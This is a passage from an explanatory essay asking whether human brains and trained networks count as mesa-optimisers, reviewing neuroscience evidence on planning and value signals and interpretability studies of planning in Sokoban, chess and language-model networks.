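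Kuperwajs and colleagues review several studies that found such sequences in people. Some are fast, with steps 40 to 200 milliseconds apart, and researchers have linked these to planning. Using a newer method of analysis, researchers have also found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step, first in the hippocampus and later in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Kuperwajs and colleagues think this slower process is probably closer to what planning feels like.

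The difference in speed affects how much a person could search. Someone with five seconds to choose a move in four-in-a-row could step through about six positions at the slow speed and between 25 and 125 at the fast speed. Six positions is little more than a single line of play, while the fast process could cover a small search tree. Nobody yet knows whether the two processes serve different functions in planning. The fast sequences might be replay of the kind that Gillespie and colleagues attribute to memory, in which case counting them as search steps would greatly exaggerate how much people search.

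Other recordings from people tie this activity more closely to goals. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* (2023) reports that while people planned, their hippocampus carried information about the sequence that led to their goal. Sequences that ended at the same goal produced more similar activity than sequences that led to different goals, even though the sequences overlapped equally in both cases. As people followed the route, the hippocampus also represented the key decision point before they reached it. This suggests that people organise a route around its goal and key decision point, which would save effort in a search. But the activity could equally reflect how they remember a route they have already chosen.

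Kaplan, King and colleagues (2017), in *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions*, studied people planning in environments new to them, so the participants could not have been recalling a familiar route. The hippocampus interacted more with part of the prefrontal cortex when a plan required more deliberation, especially if the person then chose correctly. This fits well with a search that draws on memory, but it doesn't show what information the two regions exchanged.

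One study comes closer to showing evaluation. In a two-player version of the two-step task, a computer opponent decided which pair of options the person would get. To play well, the person had to work out what the opponent would do, as in four-in-a-row. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that researchers found brain activity that tracked the value of individual steps in this decision tree. A search would need those values to compare its branches, but the activity, like the chess network's "king safety" signal, may stand for something else.

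Recordings from rats show particular paths most clearly, including paths to new goals, but researchers dispute whether rats hold several paths in mind to compare them. Recordings from people show signs that they simulate steps and assign values to them, but show much less clearly which alternatives a person has in mind at any moment. Neither kind of recording can establish the remaining mark, that the choice depends on the evaluation. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the activity and see whether the choice changes.

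### Interrupting the signal

Pfeiffer and Foster cite an experiment in which researchers detected ripples in waking rats as they began and cut them short with pulses of electricity. This impaired the rats' working memory, which holds what has just happened, but not their memory of fixed rules. In the M-shaped maze, a rat needs working memory to choose an outer arm, because the correct arm depends on where it went last. It needs only its memory of fixed rules to return to the middle.

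Ripples therefore affect choices. But a pulse destroys whatever the ripple contained, and a rat will do equally badly whether it has lost its memory of the last arm or its plan for the next. A sharper test would be to cut short only the ripples that represented one arm, then check whether the rat became less likely to choose that arm.

The theta rhythm allows a better comparison, because researchers can disrupt it in one part of the maze at a time. If rats use sweeps to choose between arms, disrupting the rhythm should impair them most on the stem, just before the fork. Nakano and colleagues describe two experiments that interfered with the medial septum, a region that helps to drive the rhythm. Quirk and colleagues found that disruption impaired rats only when it occurred on the return arm, after they had made their choice. Zhang and colleagues found that stimulation on the stem had no effect,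 but stimulation in the area where rats waited between runs reduced the number of ripples and made them less accurate.

These results are more consistent with the idea that a rat stores something about its last trip as it returns, and perhaps consults it while it waits. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that it picks an arm by sweeping down both on the way to the fork. Something similar may be true of people. Gedankien and colleagues (2025) gave people a drug that blocks one of the brain's chemical signals, and concluded that the theta rhythm in the human hippocampus matters for forming memories but not for retrieving them. None of these tasks required much planning, though. A rat that only has to alternate between two arms could manage without sweeps even if it would need them in a more complicated maze.

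The evidence from brain damage is also mixed. Nakano and colleagues cite a study in which people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus had trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones. Someone who can't picture a future scene will presumably struggle to compare several, but the study didn't test choice. More direct evidence about choice comes from substances that the body turns into dopamine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, these substances affect the balance between model-based and model-free choices in the two-step task. Researchers can therefore shift how much people rely on a model, but this result doesn't show which part of the calculation has changed.

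Even finding a new route doesn't always require the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals whose hippocampus had been disabled could reach a goal by paths they had never taken, provided that the goal stayed in the same place. Animals can also navigate by heading for a landmark. An animal that knows its food is beside a tall white card can set off towards the card from anywhere in the room and correct its course as it goes, without trying out routes in advance.

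## Does the brain hold an explicit objective?

Even if people compare possible futures before they act, they are optimisers in the strict sense only if their brains also explicitly hold the standard they use to compare them. Barnett doubted that brains do this, while Wei Dai thought Barnett was reading too much into the word "explicit".

### What makes an objective explicit?

Dai suggested that the objective might lie in the connections of some network in the brain, and asked why that should disqualify humans as optimisers. Barnett replied that information is explicit only if one could extract it easily, and predicted that extracting any coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult.

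The result of this test depends on who extracts the information. A neuroscientist may struggle to read information that the brain uses easily.

*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) addresses the same problem and argues that information is more explicit the less computation its user needs to extract it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" refer to the same number, but most people have to work out the second. Someone who has memorised the powers of five hardly has to. Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree, and it can increase with practice. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats it as a matter of degree, but keeps a requirement about how the system stores the information.

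By Kirsh's measure, an objective in the brain's connections could be explicit, as Dai thought, if the brain can readily use it to score a new option. Barnett's measure is more relevant to safety researchers who hope to read an AI system's objective from the outside, because the objective must be accessible to them as well as to the system.

A system can also behave as if it had a goal that it doesn't store anywhere. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the thought "I should get my queen out early".

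Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described how a chess program might bring its queen out early without having that as an explicit goal. The program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move seemed aggressive enough. If the programmer had designed the test of aggressiveness for later stages of the game, few opening moves would pass it, and the queen would come out early. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good players could exploit to draw out its queen. Cummins remarks that early use of the queen is then really the opponent's goal.

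Cummins also distinguishes between representing a rule and executing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing the rule "if pulled, stretch". Even if the chess program contained an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins would not say that the program believed it should do so. The program couldn't reason from the instruction or check it against evidence, as it can with the positions of the pieces.

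This suggests that we can test for an objective by trying to replace it without changing the rest of the system. In a route planner, we can replace travel time with distance. The chess program has no "early queen" goal to replace, so we would have to change how it judges aggressiveness or controls the centre, which would alter much else about its play.

### A lander that switches between rules

Barnett's red-seeking lunar lander also appears to have a goal that it doesn't represent. Its program is a switch statement, a list of cases with an action for each. If the red ground is to the left, the lander runs its left thruster at 45% power and its right thruster at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. It never scores possible courses or landing sites.

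Barnett thought an agent with this structure could become very capable if its actions were elaborate subroutines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". Hubinger replied that such an agent would be optimising for an objective that depends on the case. He saw no reason to expect objectives to be smooth or tidy.

Barnett countered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could describe this person as maximising the chance of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails, but Barnett found that unnatural. We could equally describe a calculator as maximising the probability of whatever its source code makes it output.

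Barnett is right that the combined objective adds little, since the person has no use for the "lawyer" half after the coin lands heads. But the person still has to find out which medical schools might accept them and how to pay the fees, and to reject any plan that doesn't end in a medical degree. They judge their plans by the standard "become a doctor". Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser's objective as the criterion it is "actively" using to select among possible outputs. By this definition, each subroutine that searches has an objective while it runs. The calculator and the original lander have none, since the calculator doesn't search and the lander fires its thrusters at fixed strengths.

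A commenter on Barnett's post imagined an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins and walks forward when it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action likely to give it the most grandchildren. The commenter thought the first two rules made no meaningful difference to whether the agent was an optimiser. People may be like this agent, except that what they search for changes from one day to the next.

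### Pricing grape juice in apple juice

Some of the best evidence that the brain scores options comes from experiments on monkeys. In a 2006 experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys a choice between two juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, just above the eyes.

A monkey that prefers grape juice will still choose apple juice if there is enough of it. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey offered one unit of grape juice or three of apple takes the grape half the time. One unit of grape juice is therefore worth about three units of apple juice to this monkey. With that exchange rate, we can put any offer on a single scale, here in units of apple juice:

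| Offer | Value of the grape juice | Value of the apple juice | Likely choice | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 | 6 | Apple | 6 |
| 2 grape or 4 apple | 6 | 4 | Grape | 6 |

The researchers found neurons that tracked these values. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they fired at about the same rate for six units of apple juice as for two of grape. A third group signalled only which juice the monkey had chosen. The cells responded the same way whichever side a juice appeared on and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

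Many neuroscientists have concluded that the brain compares unlike things by converting them into a "common currency", a single scale of value. In male macaques, neurons in one brain region track how much juice the animal will give up to look at a picture of a female. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that part of the same region in people tracks the exchange rate between money and attractive faces, but disputes the common-currency interpretation. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes value signals tied to one sense, such as sight, from more general ones.

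In a later experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad added a third juice. Cells that tracked the value of one juice did so regardless of which other juice was on offer. Choices based on such stable values can't be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods significantly more often than other people.

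Stimulating the neurons tests more directly whether choices depend on them. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a weak current could raise the value of an offer and bias choices towards it, while a strong current disrupted valuation. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that stimulation could also disrupt the comparison between offers without changing their values. These experiments go further than the recordings of sweeps and replay because the researchers altered an evaluation and this changed the choice.

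The review *Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes subjective values as "represented explicitly at the neuronal level". If so, the brain contains scores that it uses to compare options, much as a route planner contains travel times. But the scores are not quite the same as the standard that produces them. If a neuron's firing in a monkey's brain seems to represent a value of 3, that doesn't show how the brain calculated the value, and the calculation may be spread over many connections.

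### Signals that may not be value

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that activity in this region varies with value, but deny that this shows the brain computes value. A better offer also attracts more attention and makes an animal respond more vigorously. Some neurons might signal attention or vigour instead, or the identity of each option. If an experiment uses only three options, a neuron that responds differently to each may happen to respond most to the best and least to the worst. Signalling identity would also explain why other neurons do the reverse and most show no relationship with value.

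That explanation works best for experiments with a few fixed rewards. The juice experiment varied the amounts, and cells that signalled identity would be unlikely to respond the same way to six units of apple juice and two of grape.

Hayden and Niv also point to a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think these neurons signal which option the animal prefers. If so, the activity results from the comparison, and we still don't know what the brain compared.

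Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret the same experiment differently. The same neurons may have to represent the value of ice creams one day and cars the next, but their firing rate is limited, so they adjust to the range of values on offer. For example, a neuron that fires at most 20 times a second could add 10 spikes a second per unit of value when offers run from 0 to 2, but only 2 when they run from 0 to 10. A reward worth 2 in both settings would then produce 20 spikes a second in the first and 4 in the second.

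This adjustment could distort choices if the two juices had different ranges. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the ranges did not change monkeys' preferences, so later steps in the decision must correct for the adjustment. The neurons also adapt to which drinks are available. According to WashU Medicine, cells that assigned a value to grape juice will later assign one to kiwi punch if the animal is offered that.

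Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode value, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen the two together. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. They add that the response should stay the same when researchers make an animal prefer something without making it more valuable, for instance by showing it more often. But studies have found that such shifts in preference do change activity in this region.

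A defender of value signals could reply that the extra exposure made the thing more valuable to the animal. Hayden and Niv object that if we explain every change in preference as a change in value, "value" becomes just another word for what the animal chooses. The objective we considered earlier, "whatever the person ends up preferring", has the same problem.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that experiments damaging or switching off the orbitofrontal cortex have produced conflicting results, and that several other regions also carry value signals. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) seems to contradict the value theory, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had argued that the central part of the region matters for these choices and that damage to the medial part leaves them intact.

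Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced. The region may instead help them predict what will happen, in which case it would belong more to the world model used in search than to the objective. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still treats value as one of several competing theories of what the region does.

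### Choosing without a score

Hayden and Niv think the brain can compute values when it needs to, but usually has easier ways to choose. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. In experiments where people have to uncover information about their options, they tend to compare all the options on one feature, then move on to the next. Someone calculating a value for each option would more naturally examine all the features of one option before starting on another.

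Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat and prefers whichever of two flats wins on more features:

| | Monthly rent | Size | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | £800 | 40 m² | 25 minutes |
| Flat B | £900 | 60 m² | 35 minutes |
| Flat C | £1,000 | 50 m² | 15 minutes |

Ruth prefers flat A to B for its rent and journey, B to C for its rent and size, and C to A for its size and journey. Because these preferences are circular, we can't give each flat a single score such that she always picks the higher one. She is still clearly searching, since she considers several candidates, evaluates them and chooses on that basis. Whether she has an objective depends on how strictly we take the requirement that candidates "score high". This might not matter much in practice, since Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that choices are usually consistent and that circular ones tend to appear under carefully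 designed conditions.

People can also make up a scale as they go. In decision by sampling, one of the theories that Hayden and Niv cite, a person judges an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind. If Ruth is looking at a flat that rents for £900 and remembers four other rents, three of them higher, the flat seems cheap. If she has just been talking to a friend from a cheaper town, lower rents come to mind and the same flat seems expensive. In both cases she scores the rent without using a lasting scale of what money is worth to her.

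Preference reversals are harder to reconcile with a lasting scale of values. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but demand a higher price to sell the second. If they consulted the same stored values both times, their answers should agree. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic therefore proposed that people construct their preferences when asked, and that the result depends partly on the question.

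An inconsistent choice doesn't prove that the brain assigns no values to options, because the brain could make an error when comparing them. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) looks for the causes of biased choices in the neurons that represent offers and decisions. Inconsistency still makes it harder to infer a stored scale of values from choices alone.

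Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that people may differ in how they compare options. Some people's choices best fitted a model that compares whole options, while others' best fitted one that compares them feature by feature. Activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to reward, followed whichever method best explained that person's choices. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual method. These results are a problem for reading striatal activity as the value of an option, since in some people it seems to reflect how the options differ on particular features.

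### Looking for the worst option

In nearly all experiments on value, people try to choose the thing they like most, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated reward from fit with the task by sometimes asking people to choose the thing they liked least.

They ran two main studies with 30 people each. Participants first rated products from 0 to 10 by how much they wanted them. They then saw sets of four and picked the best item in one block of trials and the worst in another. If attractive rewards make people act faster, participants should choose faster from a set they rated 7, 8, 8 and 9 than from one they rated 1, 2, 2 and 3, whatever the instruction. People did choose faster from the more attractive sets when picking the best item, but more slowly when picking the worst.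 The pattern was the same in a follow-up study in which people could really receive one of the products.

Participants in the second study made their choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the regions that neuroscientists associate with value rose with how much better the chosen item fitted the instruction than the other items did. Picking out a 1 from a group of 8s as the worst would thus produce about as much activity as picking out a 9 from a group of 2s as the best. Frömer and colleagues found no region where activity tracked how much more rewarding the chosen item was than the rest, even when they lowered their standard of evidence.

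The value regions also responded to how rewarding the whole set was, regardless of the instruction. Frömer and colleagues suggest that this reflects an automatic reaction to the products that happens alongside the choice. For example, a person looking for the worst chocolate in a box may still be pleased to see many good ones.

These results weaken the case for a fixed reward scale that settles every choice but strengthen the case for a temporary objective. When the researchers changed one instruction, people began to choose by a different standard, as the route planner would if we replaced time with distance. People might have kept the same scale for both tasks and looked for the lowest number instead of the highest, but their objective would still have changed, just as the objective of Filan's maze program was the negative of its badly named "utility" variable.

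The scanner evidence is less certain than the evidence from people's choices. Scanners average activity over large groups of neurons, so single cells might still hold a fixed scale. Frömer and colleagues also point out that people tend to feel more confident when one item clearly fits the task, so the activity could reflect their confidence in a choice instead of the comparison that led to it.

### Rewards, preferences and plans for June

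When people talk about what the brain optimises for, they may mean the signals that train it, a lasting set of preferences, or the goal of a particular task. These three differ in the evidence for them and in their relevance to the definition.

Neuroscientists mainly link dopamine's role in learning to prediction errors, though dopamine is often described as the brain's reward. A prediction error is the reward someone gets minus the reward they expected, which is the "reward − old value" part of the learning rule we used for the two-step task. If the coffee at a new café is better than you expected, the error is positive, and you become more likely to go back.

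Such a signal can train behaviour without giving the learner any values to compare. Hayden and Niv describe actor-critic learning, which many researchers think the brain may use. The critic predicts how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor learns which action to take. Whenever an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions, so that it always takes the third. This earns the most juice possible, but nobody could tell from those strengths that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

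People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of another two lost less often. Suppose one winning option pays £1 on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, while one losing option costs £1 on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. The worse winning option then earns 25p on average, and the better losing option costs 25p. Yet when people chose between those two, they tended to pick the one that lost money. They had apparently learned which option to choose and which to avoid within each pair, without keeping track of what the options were worth.

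In the terms of the 2019 definition, prediction errors resemble the score that trains a neural network. They shape what a person does later, but they aren't necessarily what the person is trying to achieve. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, considers a person for whom they were the goal. This person would want whatever the deeper parts of their brain are set up to reward, and Byrnes suggests that hedonism comes closest to this. Someone who gives up sugar to protect their teeth is judging their plans by something other than that reward.

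A lasting utility function would be a stored standard that scores every outcome a person might face and stays much the same over time. Preference reversals and Shah's observation that people change their aims both count against the idea that people have one. The juice experiments don't establish one, because they show stable values for only a few drinks over a short period. Padoa-Schioppa suggested only that the neurons might explain why decisions are consistent in the short term.

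The evidence is much better for goals that people adopt for a particular task. Suppose Tom owes £3,000 and wants to pay it off in the five months before June. A Saturday job would bring in £500 a month, or £2,500 in total. Selling his car would bring in £2,000 at once and save him £220 a month, or £3,100 in total. Only selling the car meets the goal, so he chooses that. If he then learns that he will need the car for work, he can change the goal to "pay off as much as possible by June and keep the car", and the Saturday job becomes the better plan.

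This goal is explicit even by Barnett's test, since we can extract it by asking Tom. It also meets Cummins's conditions for representing something, because Tom can reason from it and question it. A plan either meets the goal or doesn't, but that is enough to score the plan, as it was for the agent that earned 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise.

Tom could be wrong about his own reasons, as the coffee drinkers in Mazar and Wood's study seem to have been. He may say he is selling the car to clear his debts when he is really tired of driving. A better test is to change the goal and see whether his choice changes too. Frömer and colleagues did this with their instructions, and Collins and colleagues did something similar when they gave people the rules of unfamiliar games. In both experiments, people adopted the new standard at once, without first needing slow training through rewards.

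### Is a temporary goal enough?

Hubinger and colleagues did not specify how long an objective must last. If Tom compares plans by whether they would clear his debt by June, he meets the requirement for an explicit objective while he is comparing them. He doesn't need a lasting utility function, or a plan that his dopamine system would reinforce.

The evidence supports something more like a series of objectives, some of which last for years and others for the length of a board game. This is a weaker claim than the one Hubinger and colleagues made when they wrote of "the objective function stored in the human brain", as if there were only one.

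It is also unclear where people's goals come from. Tom may have compared clearing his debt with taking a holiday and decided that the debt worried him more. In that case, he chose his goal by search too, with peace of mind as the objective. Or he may have opened a letter from the bank and formed the goal on the spot, without weighing alternatives. If most goals arise in the second way, people search for ways to reach their goals much more than they search for the goals themselves, and no single objective explains why they pursue one goal after another.

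That would matter for the danger Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, which they describe in a footnote as a system that optimises for a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that a system which searches would have a coherent objective, but admitted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Tom's search for a way out of debt is coherent until June, but we may learn very little from it about what he will want in July.

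When the definition appeared, one reader asked whether AI systems would represent their objectives about as explicitly as humans do. Another commenter thought that systems that owe their abilities mainly to size and computing power would probably do so, while systems built from many parts, each designed for a particular role, would represent their objectives more explicitly and be easier to interpret. But the commenter suspected that the first kind would work better with enough computing power.

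## How was search found in trained networks, and could people be tested the same way?

Researchers have much better access to an artificial network than to a brain. They can record every part of it, replay the same decision as often as they like, and change one number inside it to see what happens. Their methods for finding plans in networks combine into a test with four steps:

1. Decode a candidate plan from the network's internal activity.
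2. Show that the plan is there before the actions it describes.
3. Alter the plan and check that the actions change to match.
4. Change the goal and check that the network produces a plan to suit it.

Decoding a plan early shows only that the network contains the information. Altering the plan shows whether the network uses it, and changing the goal helps show whether the network constructs its plans or has stored them.

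### Arrows on a Sokoban board

The most thorough evidence comes from the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues presented as a mesa-optimiser. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The network learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of how boxes move or a search procedure. It carries its internal activity from one move to the next and does three rounds of calculation before each move.

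Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read plans from a network of this type. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from the activity at one point in a network. Some of their probes took the activity for one square of the board and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Others predicted the agent's own movements. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little calculation of its own, yet it did far better than a probe that was given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

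They then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers changed the network's activity so that, according to the probe, the plan avoided the short route and set off along the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way 98.8% of the time and pushed the box the long way 80.6% of the time. With random changes of similar size, it walked the long way 28% of the time and pushed the box the long way 4% of the time.

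Probes can also mislead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe that predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Altering the activity it read changed the agent's action as intended about half the time, on levels much harder than those Bush's team had built. Their probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but altering the activity it read had the intended effect only 7% of the time. That probe had mostly picked up activity that accompanied the agent's movements without controlling them.

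### Backing out of a dead end

Taufeeque and colleagues later found that they could read the plan without a probe. They examined 96 grids in the network's memory, each laid out like the board, and found that 59 held parts of the plan. In one grid, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what those 59 grids had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by about 10%.

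The network builds its plan from both ends, starting one trail at a box and another at a target. It extends the trails with each round of calculation, in a straight line where possible. When the trails meet, they form a route. The connections that extend a trail encode where a box ends up after a push, so they contain part of a model of the game.

If a trail runs into a wall, the network puts a negative number there. The connections that lengthened the trail then spread this number back along it, so the trail fades and another can replace it. To test this, the researchers took a level with a dead end and made the negative number positive. The trail no longer faded, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels. The change stopped the fading 85% of the time in grids for the more distant part of the plan, but only 49% in grids for roughly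 the next ten moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

The network also chooses between routes. On each square, the number for one direction reduces the numbers for the others. Suppose "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and in each round each loses half the other's value. After one round they are at 0.35 and 0.2, and after two at 0.25 and 0.025. In the third, "down" falls to zero, so a small initial lead is enough to settle the choice. When the researchers cut the connections between two directions, both routes stayed active.

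This discovery matters because the 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network did not search. The researchers had found a plan, but no sign that the network held several plans at once or scored each one separately. They later found the competing trails and something like a score, which is the strength of each trail. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, which is roughly what the competing trails do.

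### Walking in circles to think

The network solves more levels if it sees the opening position for several extra steps before it has to move. Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plan kept improving over 15 extra rounds of calculation, as we would expect if the trails take time to meet. In levels that the network solves only with extra time, going without it leads the network to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes.

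The network also learned to delay its moves, which gives it more time to plan. Early in a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses a tenth of a point with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments outside them. When they gave the network six extra steps of computation without penalty, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

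Chess players also take longer over positions where looking ahead would help, but we have to guess what they do with that time, whereas researchers could watch the plan improve in the Sokoban network.

### A goal with a missing part

It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. It represents where the targets are, and the numbers on a trail act somewhat like a score because they come from targets and obstacles and determine which route the network chooses. But training also penalised the network for every step, and Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the plan that represents a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter trail joins up sooner.

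They showed this by giving the network two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each complete except for its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

The network's preference for short routes is therefore like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. There is no stored goal of saving steps that we could replace with another. The goal of reaching a target is more explicit, since the network plans new routes when the targets are in different places. This makes the network slightly retargetable, but we couldn't make it line the boxes up along a wall instead. In a talk, the team described the network as having only "sort of a value function".

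### Looking ahead in chess

The first strong evidence of this kind from a powerful game-playing network came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through its layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

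For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the changed board. The most surprising of the squares that mattered was the one where the player would land on their next turn, after the opponent's reply. On average, replacing its activity in one of the later layers had an effect equivalent to cutting the chance of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the changed square and the square of the immediate move, the most influential square would have cut it only to about 37%.

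A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A single number controlled how much information passed from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero cut a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less.

These results show look-ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, and in some of them the interventions had no effect. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan about an informal test of whether the network compares lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning attack, the network still rated the position as winning when the researchers interfered with one of them, but not with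 both.

Cruz (2025) tested this more systematically in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines. Interfering with the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other, and interfering with a later move often had the same effect. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

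Even a working look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was the network's first choice partway through its calculation but not at the end. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe moves, and the right move usually began a line involving a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

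Leela's network has a more explicit objective than the Sokoban network, because one of its outputs estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles where it discarded the right move, that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The network can therefore score positions by their chance of winning without always choosing the move that scores best.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

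Language models produce text one piece at a time, which makes planning harder to recognise. Suppose a model has written a line of verse ending in "bright". It might write the next line word by word and find a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it might choose "night" first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first. In their key experiment, as described in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), they suppressed the activity for the planned word and inserted another word instead. This changed how the line ended, but only if they did it at the line break, before the model began the next line.

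Other models often contain the same information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in all three model families they tested, and more easily in larger models. But altering that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The rest went on using the word at the end of the previous line. From decoding alone, the researchers would have concluded that there was planning in every family.

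Planning a line also involves choosing words that lead to the rhyme, as well as choosing the rhyme early. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls these backward planning and forward planning. A writer who plans backward and switches from "night" to "kite" should change the middle of the line as well as the end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by steering Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme. The larger models often used the new rhyme, but the words before it suited it no better than the original words did. *What's the plan?* reports that a different method of steering did affect the words in between, so it is still unclear whether models plan backward.

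*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that some models represent a word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" rather than "a" before it, but that even large models seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets. Planning may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained to find paths, the computation before the first output contained much information about later steps, whereas in a grammar task this information declined steadily the further ahead the step was.

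All of this concerns planning that the model does not write down. A model that reasons in text before answering can search in that text by listing options, evaluating each and choosing one, whether or not it also searches internally. We can read that search directly, as we can read a person's list of options on paper.

### What counts as finding search?

Hudson thought "search" was too broad a target and warned that some searches may have no consistent objective to find. Research on the Sokoban network partly supports both worries. In 2024, the researchers looked for a separate score for each plan and didn't find one, because the network used the strength of the trails instead. They succeeded once they had traced how it extends, prunes and selects routes, which is close to Hudson's advice to look for the parts of a search. They also found that the network's apparent preference for short routes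 was not part of any stored objective, which supports the worry about objectives.

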